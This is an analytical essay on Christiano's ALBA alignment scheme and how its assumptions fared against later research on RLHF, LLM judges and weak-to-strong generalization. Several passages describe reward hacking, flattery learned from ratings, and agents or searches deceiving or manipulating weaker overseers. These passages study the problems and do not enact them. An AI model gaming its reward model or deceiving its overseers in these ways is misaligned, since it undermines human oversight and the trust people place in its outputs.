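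Christiano addressed compounding in October 2016 with what he called reliability amplification, which turns an agent that usually works into one that works much more reliably. In his model, the system draws three agents at random from a distribution. Each agent is well-behaved on every input with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. The agents talk for a while, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random from those with the most votes.

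With ε at 0.1%, the chance of drawing two or more adversaries is about three in a million. The more common case is one adversary among three, which happens about 0.3% of the time. Voting then helps only if the two well-behaved agents can recognize good proposals better than chance. Christiano added the scheme to his ALBA code, but he listed several ways in which it is harder than ordinary redundancy:

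- A question may have many good answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, each agent picks at random, and the agents with good answers can't agree, then nothing marks out the bad answer and the error rate stays at 1%.
- In a long task, each agent may have its own plan. Choosing one agent's first step commits the group to a plan that the others might be unable to continue if that agent fails.
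- The agents must have similar abilities. A much smarter adversary can steer the group towards failures too subtle for the others to foresee.
- Arguing takes time, which leaves less for the task itself.

Reliability amplification makes an agent somewhat less capable, and capability amplification makes it somewhat less reliable, so ALBA needs a combination of the two that increases both capability and reliability. Christiano thought it quite plausible that such a combination would work, but "definitely not a sure thing", and he thought cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach if it didn't.

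One way to make errors more independent is to train very different models. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano once described using a million diverse predictors of human behaviour and consulting real people where the predictions differed. By 2018, Christiano was pessimistic about that idea. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable and thought that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed".

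Training on scores gives ALBA some protection that pure imitation lacks. Suppose an overseer scores actions from 0 to 1 and makes a random mistake 1% of the time. A bad action that deserves 0.2 then has an expected score of at most 0.208, and a good one that deserves 0.9 still has at least 0.891, so the trainee learns to prefer the good action. However, this works only for random mistakes. If the overseer consistently overrates a certain kind of answer, a search for high scores will find answers of that kind.

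### Aligned parts and unaligned wholes

Yudkowsky's main challenge was that the whole system might not be aligned even if every part is reliable and well-meaning, because a group can run a process that none of its members understands.

Christiano had described an amplified system to Yudkowsky as people who each work for a single day, passing messages without anyone seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing the language. Unlike Searle, Yudkowsky thought the system as a whole could understand Chinese even though the person inside didn't. If the system ordered food from a restaurant in Chinese, the person couldn't make the order reflect their own taste. In the same way, he argued, an agent's good intentions affect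 only what the agent understands.

As a test case, he imagined a group of workers who know arithmetic and could learn algebra in a day. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus. He could see how they might mechanically carry out the steps of a powerful program, but then their good intentions would not affect what the program did. They might also run a search for the answers they would approve of most, but he expected the search to manipulate them if it were much smarter than they were.

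Yudkowsky also questioned a comparison with AlphaGo, which improved by training on the results of its own searches. That worked because the rules of Go determine who won. An amplified agent has only its own judgment as a standard. If thinking longer eventually stops improving that judgment, training on the results won't improve the agent further.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. He thought misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, so he planned to start with weak agents free of harmful optimization, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can carry out an unaligned search, and that amplification works only if it can increase ability without causing such a search. He also agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long, but he expected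 people to eventually reach good enough answers. He thought the disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be broken into pieces, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

This answers the charge that ALBA rests on a plain fallacy, but it also weakens the bootstrapping lemma, which now holds only if amplification adds no harmful optimization. To apply the lemma, someone has to be able to recognize harmful optimization in a system smarter than any of its parts. One of the open problems Christiano listed was to better understand which forms of optimization cause trouble, though he thought other approaches to alignment faced this problem too.

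A year earlier, Jessica Taylor's *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017) had explained why progress on this kind of problem is hard. A formal analysis of amplification would need a model of people as reasoners with limited computing power. No existing model predicted that a scheme like HCH would work, and even with such a model, someone would have to show that real people fit it. Taylor thought it was plausible that amplification, informed oversight and a "red team" searching for failures would each work. But she had come to think that plausibility arguments are very hard to act on, because they rarely come with a detailed model that could lead to a proof.

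Taylor also objected that ALBA covers only systems whose power comes from learning. A developer might instead expect a system to be powerful because, for example, it resembles a human brain, it evolved in one large simulated world, or people understood reasoning well enough to program it. ALBA offers no aligned equivalent of such systems. Taylor still admired the agenda for attempting the whole problem and said it had significantly improved her understanding of alignment.

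Christiano mostly agreed with her description. On the scope of ALBA, he replied that learning was already the main component of powerful AI and posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques under discussion. He also said that learning was where he got stuck when he tried to analyse the alternatives. He expected theory to progress without a full model of human reasoning. He didn't expect a formal proof for amplification, but thought researchers should aim for an argument from plausible empirical assumptions backed by very good evidence.

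A commenter on Taylor's post doubted that such evidence could be strong enough. Without knowing what good reasoning is, people can only compare the system's conclusions with those of people thinking under ideal conditions, and this comparison might miss rare cases. Christiano answered that an aligned AI has to be competent and help people stay in control while they do their own reflecting, but it doesn't have to reach the same conclusions they would. He compared the system to a toaster designed by an engineer less capable than the buyer in every respect. A buyer who watched the engineer build it and then checked that it makes toast can reasonably use it without a theory of toaster design.

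The commenter accepted that people can safely use toasters and physics textbooks, but thought that AI would need much stronger assurances. A textbook might contain subtle mistakes that lead its readers to reason badly about certain questions. Nobody can exploit such mistakes now, but that could change once other superintelligent systems exist. The commenter also worried that amplification would lose information, because hearing an argument changes a person's mind in ways they can't fully write down. A system that keeps only the written notes from each short session may seem fine over a day and still reach different conclusions from a person who thinks for a year.

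## Which assumptions about learning human judgment did pretrained models bear out?

ALBA needs a learner that can predict what its overseer will say about an answer. Assumptions (a) to (d) concern this ability. Christiano had very little to test them on when he made them, but evidence began to arrive in 2017, some of it from his own experiments, and much more has since come from pretrained models.

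### (a) Judgment as a prediction problem

In *Efficient feedback*, a post about training a system to answer questions, Christiano came closest to describing present practice. People could write answers for the system to copy, but then it would get no reward for a good answer that differs from the human one, and it would never learn to do things people don't do, such as admitting ignorance of common-sense facts. People could instead rate the system's own answers, but they would have to keep doing so because the answers change as the system learns.

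His solution was to train an "evaluator" to predict the ratings and to use its predictions to train the question-answering system, with both learning in parallel. He wasn't sure whether the evaluator should score answers or compare them. Comparisons still work as answers improve, whereas people would have to keep adjusting a scale of scores. He called the approach very straightforward but suspected it would be hard to make it work well.

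Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried this on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watches two clips of the learner's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices while the learner practises to maximise the predicted reward.

The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number. Let R₁ and R₂ be the totals for the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

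P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the totals are 2 and 1, P is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. The training program then applies a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the sum of these penalties as small as possible. Suppose people pick clip 1 in 80% of comparisons like this one. The penalty is then lowest when the totals differ by log(0.8 / 0.2), about 1.39, so training widens the gap from 1 to 1.39. Only the gap matters, since adding 5 to both totals changes nothing. The model can therefore learn a scale of rewards from people who never name a number. (The formula dates from 1952, and chess ratings use the same idea. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time,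 which lowers the 73% to 71%.)

With 700 human comparisons per task, the learners nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although they never saw the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. In the best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons to do backflips and land upright. Those comparisons took less than an hour of human time. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment.

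One failure supports Christiano's earlier argument for consulting people throughout a system's life. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of what mattered. In the table-tennis game Pong, the learner sometimes avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on forever. However, the researchers chose pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed, rather than choosing at random as in the counterfactual loop. On some tasks, their method worked worse than random choice.

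Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to the language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers in sets of four to nine, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per set. The reward model gave each whole answer a single score, and the formula above turned two scores into a probability.

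The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. Contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have.

Better predictions may have been possible. Suppose the same share *q* of people prefer the more popular answer in every pair. Two people then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 72.6% when *q* is about 84%. A predictor that always chose the more popular answer would be right about 84% of the time. But if everyone agrees on some pairs and splits evenly on the rest, no predictor can beat 72.6%. The reward models may therefore have been close to the best possible accuracy or more than ten points below it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

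Assumption (a) has held up well for judgments that people can make quickly about a clip or an answer. Christiano co-wrote both papers, so they continue his line of work, though other researchers had already tried learning from comparisons on simpler problems. It is less clear that predicting ratings amounts to knowing what people want. If people rate flattery highly, for example, ratings can teach a model to flatter them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) still explicitly assumed that machines can learn users' intentions accurately enough.

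### (b) Background knowledge instead of feedback

The 2017 robots started with no knowledge of people or backflips. Each new behaviour took hundreds of comparisons, and learning one taught the robot nothing about what people might want next. Christiano had expected sophisticated systems to need far less feedback, as in his example where someone asks the system to be careful with some boxes.

Christiano was vague about where the knowledge would come from. *Human in counterfactual loop* mentions "other related information", such as observations of the overseer and general rules of thumb that designers build in. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he guessed that a sophisticated learner with a few labels would need about as much data as one with no labels, so he expected most of the learning to happen without direct feedback. Language models now fill this role in a way that resembles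 what he expected, but he didn't forecast it, since he didn't name text prediction as the source of the learning.

InstructGPT was an early large test. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training data included about 13,000 prompts with example answers and 33,000 with rankings, far less than the text GPT-3 had learned from. More than 96% of this data was in English, yet the models could sometimes follow instructions in other languages, and they could answer questions about computer code. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had generalized the notion of following instructions.

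The comparison of sizes also shows how much the feedback mattered. The larger model had presumably learned more from pretraining than the smaller one, but without feedback it often didn't use that knowledge as people wanted. Pretraining made the feedback more effective, but the feedback was still necessary.

A pretrained model needed only 1,000 examples of good answers to become a fairly good general assistant, about as many examples as the robot had needed comparisons to learn its backflip. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on these examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. People then compared its answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no significant difference in 65% of comparisons with an OpenAI model that had learned from human feedback, and in 43% of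 comparisons with GPT-4, the best model of the time. LIMA also beat a model of the same size that had learned from 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that further training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. This is an even stronger claim than assumption (b), and there are reasons to doubt it:

- The 1,000 examples contained more human judgment than their number suggests. Most came from websites, and for many the researchers used questions and answers that users had already voted to the top. In a separate test, filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.
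- Only 13 examples showed the model how to turn down a harmful request. LIMA answered 24 of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. Noticing unstated objections is exactly what Christiano wanted from background knowledge.
- Style isn't everything. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) trained a smaller model on either LIMA's examples or 1,000 examples of the task at hand. On mathematics and on questions that take several steps of reasoning, the task-specific examples worked far better. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise concluded that much of the change after pretraining is stylistic but that reasoning ability may go deeper.

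Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured more directly how much feedback a pretrained model can save. They trained one model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in alignment research. A much stronger model stood in for a human expert whose time is scarce. They first trained directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 scored answers, and counted the resulting improvement as the full gain. They then replaced most of the expert's scores with scores from a reward model built from the same weaker model they were training.

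| What the reward model learned from the expert | Stories: share of the full gain | Research plans: share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the expert only helped decide when to stop) | 8% | 39% |
| Written grading guidelines in its prompt | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert scores | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Further training on the expert's written verdicts | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

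So background knowledge alone helped, but much less than background knowledge combined with several thousand verdicts. Reward models trained only on the expert's scores were also much less robust than those that learned from its written explanations as well. This fits the example of the boxes, in which a sentence of plain English replaces many labelled cases. But the "expert" was itself a language model, and its judgments may be easier for a reward model to learn than a person's.

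Assumption (b) held for ordinary requests, where pretraining has replaced most of the direct feedback that a learner starting from scratch would need. Pretraining also greatly reduces the feedback needed for harder tasks, but people still have to give a good deal of it.

### (c) Good enough predictors in time

Christiano was more confident in assumption (c) than in most others. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, he wrote that people would "certainly" have good enough predictors by the time AI was broadly human-level.

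Developers now routinely ask language models to grade other models' answers, so there are many measurements of how well these judges agree with people. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who toss coins to pick between two answers agree half the time. Many researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. If chance agreement is 50%, a raw agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6.

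A natural test of a model as a judge is whether it agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-4 on everyday prompts. *PRBench* (2025) made it for experts and models grading answers to professional questions against a checklist, and *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) made it for pairs of AI-written research reports.

| Material | Model and human | Two humans |
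|---|---|---|
| Everyday answers (Zhou and colleagues) | 78–79% | 78–82% |
| Professional answers (*PRBench*) | kappa 0.535–0.605 | kappa 0.589 |
| Research reports (*The Alien Space of Science*) | 68% | 58% |

In the last row, the model agreed with an expert more often than two experts agreed with each other. This can happen because, when two people agree 58% of the time, a perfect predictor of the majority could match an individual up to 70% of the time, as calculated earlier. The model came close to that limit, but the test covered only ten pairs of reports, and the margin of error for its agreement rate runs from 54% to 80%.

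Some comparisons of this kind overstate the model's performance. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the scores of 16 experts had an average correlation of only 0.158 with one another, and a model's scores correlated much more strongly with the experts' average. But averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores. By a standard formula, a seventeenth expert whose scores were as noisy as the others' would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the 16, so a fair test would compare the model with 0.34 rather than 0.158.

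Recent results are best for clear cases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reported that recent models were roughly 93% to 98% accurate on what it called the near-agreement part of its benchmark. Agreement is often much lower elsewhere.

**Expert subjects.** *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found that LLM judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Agreement was 89% for checking facts in hospital records and 73% for assessing mental-health counselling. When another judge checked medical concepts, its agreement with human annotators fell from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts.

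The results were worse still for replies to online hate speech. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), OLMo 2 had an average kappa of 0.107 with experts when comparing replies to the same message, and 0.390 with other models. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found a similar pattern for literature reviews. Experts agreed with each other 86% of the time on which review was more useful overall, so quality wasn't just a matter of taste. Two different models agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every aspect, including those where they matched the experts poorly. This is probably because both favor fluent, well-formatted text and give too little weight to whether the cited literature supports the claims.

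For ALBA, this means that the shared errors that weaken voting among copies of one model may also affect models from different developers.

**Disagreement among people.** When people disagree, a judge's accuracy depends on whose opinion counts. In one study from the healthcare review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Models' uncertainty seems to reflect some of this disagreement. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "uncertain", and they were uncertain on the same kinds of question as people. For most models, the most common mismatch was the model answering "uncertain" when the person had chosen an answer. This error is fairly harmless for an approval-directed agent, which can ask its user when it is unsure.

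Christiano's agents also have to predict one particular overseer rather than the average person. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict which answer an individual user would prefer. Even the best model scored below 76% in every subject. A model that has learned what people generally like can predict some of a user's preferences, because personal and general preferences overlap, but it misses those particular to the user.

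*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) grouped outputs by length and measured the judges' accuracy in each group. Accuracy generally fell with length on three of the six datasets. On another it peaked at moderate lengths, and on a fifth some models did better with longer outputs. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the judges' accuracy, which also seems to depend on what they have to notice across the document.

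The smaller reward models that developers use in training are often less accurate than the best judges. *DualEval* (2026) tested two of them on pairs where people had a clear preference. The better one predicted the human choice 74% of the time for coding and 88% for mathematics. The other, a publicly available model, was right 57% and 71% of the time. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) studied reward models that scored 83 to 95 on the usual benchmark and found that those with higher scores were not always less biased.

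Average agreement is also a poor guide to how a predictor performs when another system searches for its mistakes. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the untrained reward model's scores already correlated with the expert's. But when a learner trained against the reward model, the expert's scores improved at first and then began to fall within a few hundred training steps, while the learner continued to optimize for the reward model's score.

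Whether assumption (c) is true depends on what "good enough" and "broadly human-level" mean. If a machine can do everything people can do, it can predict people as well as they predict each other, so Christiano's claim is close to true by definition. In practice, AI systems gain some abilities before others. Ye and Benton noted that reinforcement learning has greatly improved models in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, but that nobody yet knows how to extend supervision in the same way to subjects such as diplomacy or moral philosophy. An AI system could therefore be far better than people at proving theorems but still mediocre at predicting human judgment in the areas where oversight matters most. Adequate predictors already exist for many everyday judgments, but the evidence doesn't support Christiano's "certainly" for expert judgments.

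### (d) Judging acts and stating goals

Assumption (d) is that people find it easier to judge single acts than to state their goals. For example, anyone can recognize a backflip, but there is no obvious way to write a formula that rewards a simulated robot for doing one. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave more consistent answers when comparing two clips than when scoring one.

But the acts can't be too small. The learners did much worse when the researchers showed people single frames instead of clips, and matching the earlier results would have taken many more comparisons. When clips were very short, people needed time just to understand what was happening. These results suggest that the small steps in Arthur's thinking, which Christiano had once imagined Hugh rating, may be hard to judge without much context, even though each step is simple.

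Judging an act by its consequences is even harder. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant to give.

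The two experiments also used human judgments differently. The 2017 robots added up predicted rewards over time, so they learned something like a goal from people's choices and then pursued it. InstructGPT's training was closer to an act-based design because each episode ended after the model gave one answer to a prompt and got one reward, as in the one-step problem that ALBA's agents solve.

Leike and colleagues assumed in 2018 that for many tasks people can evaluate outcomes more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. This sounds similar to (d), but (d) compares judging with stating goals rather than with doing the task. A person might find an essay easier to grade than to write and still be able to state exactly what a good essay needs. The backflip supports both claims, but most evidence that people can judge work they couldn't have done themselves is irrelevant to (d).

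Pretrained models have made it easier to state what one wants. In 2015 a programmer generally had to express a goal as a formula or as labelled examples, but now a user can write it in English. The healthcare review found that judges generally did better on narrow tasks with clear written criteria than on open-ended ones. Ye and Benton's results suggest that the better method depends on how much feedback is available. When they put material from the expert into a single general prompt, written guidelines worked better than a handful of graded examples. Training on thousands of verdicts, however, recovered far more of the gain than the guidelines did.

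Assumption (d) therefore holds where people can recognize good work but can't fully describe it, and can see enough of the work to judge it. Guidelines for grading a short story are very different from the utility function over whole futures that Christiano wanted to avoid. No one in these experiments was asked to write such a function, so the experiments don't test the comparison that mattered most to him.

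## Which assumptions did pretrained models contradict?

Assumptions (e) to (i) concern where a machine's ability comes from and how gradually people can increase it. ALBA starts with a weak learner, and each later gain in ability comes from training on the scores of a stronger overseer. But a pretrained model has learned most of what it knows before anyone scores its answers. The conflict is clearest for assumption (i), on unlabelled data, because Christiano wrote a whole post about what might happen if machines came to rely less on labels.

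### (i) Unlabelled data as an aid

Christiano probably wrote *Unsupervised learning and AI control* in 2015, because he mentioned that LeCun had written "last year" that the future was in unsupervised learning. LeCun's Reddit Q&A took place on 15 May 2014, according to Nuit Blanche's *Reddit, Meetups* (2014).

Christiano also quoted LeCun's admission that the recent successes with images and speech had all used purely supervised training. The rest of LeCun's answer, reproduced in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, is more cautious than the line about the future. He said researchers believed that unsupervised learning would be essential for video and language, but few thought they had found a good way to do it. At the time it helped mainly where labels were scarce, as in his laboratory's work on detecting pedestrians. The promising topics he listed for newcomers included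 methods that learn from sequences by predicting them. The Register (2016) reported that he still described most learning as supervised and wanted machines that could predict any part of their input, such as the next frames of a video. The first general-purpose systems to come from this approach were trained to predict text rather than video.

Christiano expected unsupervised learning to improve significantly before AI control became a serious problem, and thought this should make people more optimistic. He still preferred to work on learning from feedback, partly because nobody could say which concepts an unsupervised system would learn. He also argued that researchers can experiment on existing techniques, and that such work would be especially relevant if AI control became important surprisingly soon.

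Researchers at MIRI were more pessimistic than the AI researchers Christiano had asked. Most of them seemed to think that unsupervised learning would not solve the problem by default, so they worked on what they thought it would need, such as identifying which parts of a machine's model of the world correspond to human concepts. Christiano also had the impression that they thought people were probably doomed if reinforcement learning was all they had. He thought hardly anyone considered his own project both possible and necessary.

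Some of what he wrote describes language models rather well. He guessed that the unsupervised learning of the time, which he summed up as good prediction and learning from a few labels, was the best model of future unsupervised learning. But he mentioned unsupervised learning followed by supervised fine-tuning only as a special case in which his work on reinforcement learning would stay relevant. This combination became the standard way to build a general-purpose system, and most of the system's ability came from prediction. At least until late 2024, reward training supplemented a foundation of learning from unlabelled data, which is the reverse of assumption (i).

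Unlabelled data was less useful as a basis for control. The AI researchers were right that people would be able to give machines instructions in ordinary language, and nobody had to locate human concepts inside the model first. But pretraining alone did not make GPT-3 follow those instructions reliably, and turning it into InstructGPT required human feedback. Christiano's advice to keep working on feedback was therefore good, even though he had not foreseen what the feedback would be applied to.

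### (f) Raising ability slowly

At every stage of ALBA, an overseer shapes the agent's behaviour before the scheme raises the limit on its capabilities. Pretraining reverses this order. A single training run gives a model the abilities to write programs, summarize contracts and imitate a worried parent, and people start to shape how it uses them only afterwards.

Developers can still make a weaker model on purpose. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a series of models related to GPT-4 whose pretraining computation ranged over seven orders of magnitude. In principle, a developer could train such a series in order and have each model help to oversee the next. If each model takes ten times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier models together take only about 11% as much as the last (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1000 and so on). However, ALBA may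 need steps much smaller than a tenfold increase, and smaller steps would add more computation.

The more serious difficulty is that throttling the learner limits all its abilities at once. A small language model may be bad at arithmetic and still know the side effects of more drugs than its overseer. Making it weaker than the overseer in every subject might leave it too weak to be useful in any. Christiano knew that abilities can't be measured on a single scale, but he was planning for learners that would acquire them from the overseer's scores. The oversight lemma requires a learner less capable than its overseer, and a modern pretrained model may not meet that condition even in the first round.

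A learner trained from scratch also has to find a trick by chance before training can reinforce it. Pretraining data includes a lot of flattery, advertising and bluffing, so a pretrained model may produce answers that an overseer overrates from the start of reward training.

What developers often limit instead is how far reward training can move the model from its starting point. They subtract a penalty from the reward model's score, *r*, for an answer *y*:

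score(*y*) = *r*(*y*) − β × log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the model now gives the answer *y*, π₀(*y*) is that probability before reward training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy with the highest average score gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β). Suppose β is 1 and the original model would write some strange answer once in a million attempts. If the reward model overrates that answer by 5 points compared with all the others, the best policy still writes it only about 148 times in a million. The answer would need an advantage of 13.8 points to make up half of the output.

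This penalty partly replaces the throttle, because it makes unusual answers harder to reach even when the reward model scores them highly. It also makes unusually good answers harder to reach. In a later discussion, Christiano listed such a limit among several partial defences, but he thought people would have to fix the overseer's weaknesses anyway, because searching widely for the best action is too useful to give up.

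Assumption (f) was therefore half right. Developers can limit a learner's overall ability, but with pretrained models they generally haven't raised it in small steps under an overseer, and a limit on all abilities at once may not be able to do what ALBA requires.

### (g) An overseer stronger than the agent

If developers can't keep the model weaker than its overseer, it matters how badly things go when the overseer is weaker. Burns and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on correct answers and using it to label new examples. They trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the larger model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do.

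Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the weak labels recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

| Task | Plain training on weak labels | With an extra method |
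|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Typically about half, with GPT-4 and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the gap was small | Higher, after passing the labels through two models of intermediate size |
| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, almost never above 20% | About 10 to 20 points more |

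Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. Burns and colleagues explained that the supervisor only has to bring out abilities the student already has, not teach it new ones. In the language tasks, an added loss term strengthened this effect by reinforcing the student's own predictions. If the student gave an 80% probability that a film review was positive and the weak label said it was negative, the term pushed that probability up. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

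The weakest result was in predicting which answer people prefer. It matters most for ALBA because this task is the closest to learning an overseer's judgment. Burns and colleagues tried to improve the result by first training the student on the conversations without showing it which answers people had preferred. Even when they also stopped training at the best moment, which they could find only by checking the true preferences, the student recovered only about 30% to 40% of the gap. They concluded that plain training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

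The experiments also bear on Christiano's expectation that a more sophisticated system trained on human labels would copy the labellers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that, after limited training, larger students agreed *less* with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. But where the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data, as it began to pick up the supervisor's errors. With unlimited data, it would learn to copy the supervisor perfectly. Christiano was probably right about the end result of such training, but a pretrained model can do much better than its labels before it reaches that point.

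Later theory supports this reading. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the teacher and student are simple statistical models that can represent exactly the same functions. The student can still beat the teacher because the limited number of labels prevents it from reproducing the teacher exactly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends against training the student too long on weak labels, and finds that the supervisor itself must generalize well and be well calibrated.

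Whether a student can improve on its teacher also depends on the kind of errors the teacher makes. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) distinguishes variance (errors that would change with another sample of training data) from bias (errors that would remain). If the teacher's errors are mostly variance, a suitable student's error can always fall faster than the teacher's as data grow, unless the teacher was already tuned as well as possible. If they are mostly bias, this is possible only in some settings, and again not with an optimally tuned teacher. Variance corresponds to an overseer's random scoring mistakes, which ALBA can tolerate, and bias corresponds to consistently overrating a certain kind of answer.

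Researchers have since found better ways to use a weak supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) combines several weak models and tries to identify which of their labels are reliable when new examples differ from the old ones. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network on a weak teacher's internal activity to predict whether the teacher's labels are correct, and uses only the labels that seem trustworthy. In several subjects, students trained this way did nearly as well as students trained on correct answers. But the network presumably has to learn from some questions with known answers, which are scarce where oversight is hardest.

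*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) requires even less of the supervisor. A weak model criticizes the strong model's answer without solving the problem or judging the result, so it only has to suggest a useful change without misleading the strong model. This improved strong models on reasoning and alignment tests, though the gains depended on the quality of the criticism.

All these methods take a weak supervisor and try to get more out of the student, whereas ALBA tries to make the supervisor stronger. They show that assumption (g) isn't necessary for getting good answers out of a pretrained model. Christiano had a different reason for it, which was to stop the agent from finding answers that deceive its overseer. None of the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments was rewarded for finding such answers, because the researchers trained reward models but did not train another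 model against them. They also pointed out two ways in which their results may be too optimistic:

- Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so it may be easier for them to copy human errors than it was for these students to copy a smaller model's errors.
- The students had read human writing on many of the test subjects during pretraining. A superhuman ability that never appears in human writing may be harder to bring out.

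Pretrained models contradicted (g) as a description of how people would train AI, but this work leaves (g) largely untested as a condition for safety under strong optimization.

### (h) The failure of exact mimicry

Text prediction is imitation on a huge scale. The pretraining penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. On average, this equals the text's inherent unpredictability plus the KL divergence from person to model, one of the measures by which the useless block-stacking robot scored better. Larger models became both better imitators and more useful, whereas Christiano had thought that imitation might stop working as systems grew.

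Language models had an advantage over the robot, since they can produce any sentence a person can type. But a model can't have all the information the writer had. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Researchers call confident, plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

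Suppose a model is trained on short biographies that always give a birthday, and it has no information about one person's. If it spreads its guesses evenly over 365 days, the penalty is log(365), or about 5.9. If it says "I don't know" 90% of the time and guesses otherwise, the penalty rises to log(3650), or about 8.2, because the biographies never say that. The model that imitates the biographies most closely therefore always names a date, and is wrong 364 times out of 365. If 5% of the biographies said the date was unknown, that model would say so 5% of the time, which reflects how often the writers didn't know the date, not how often the model doesn't.

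*Against mimicry* describes the same problem in a robot that learns to stack blocks by imitating a person. The robot should stack the blocks slowly, even though the person never does. Similarly, a model should admit ignorance where the writer it imitates was sure.

Kalai and colleagues made the connection between copying and error precise. They turned a language model into a judge that calls a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and tested the judge on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. They then proved that

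error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate on the left is how often the model writes errors. V is the set of valid answers to a question, E is the set of wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from actual frequencies. A birthday question has two valid answers (the date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time and δ is zero, the model writes falsehoods at least 19% of the time. For facts that follow no pattern, the minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

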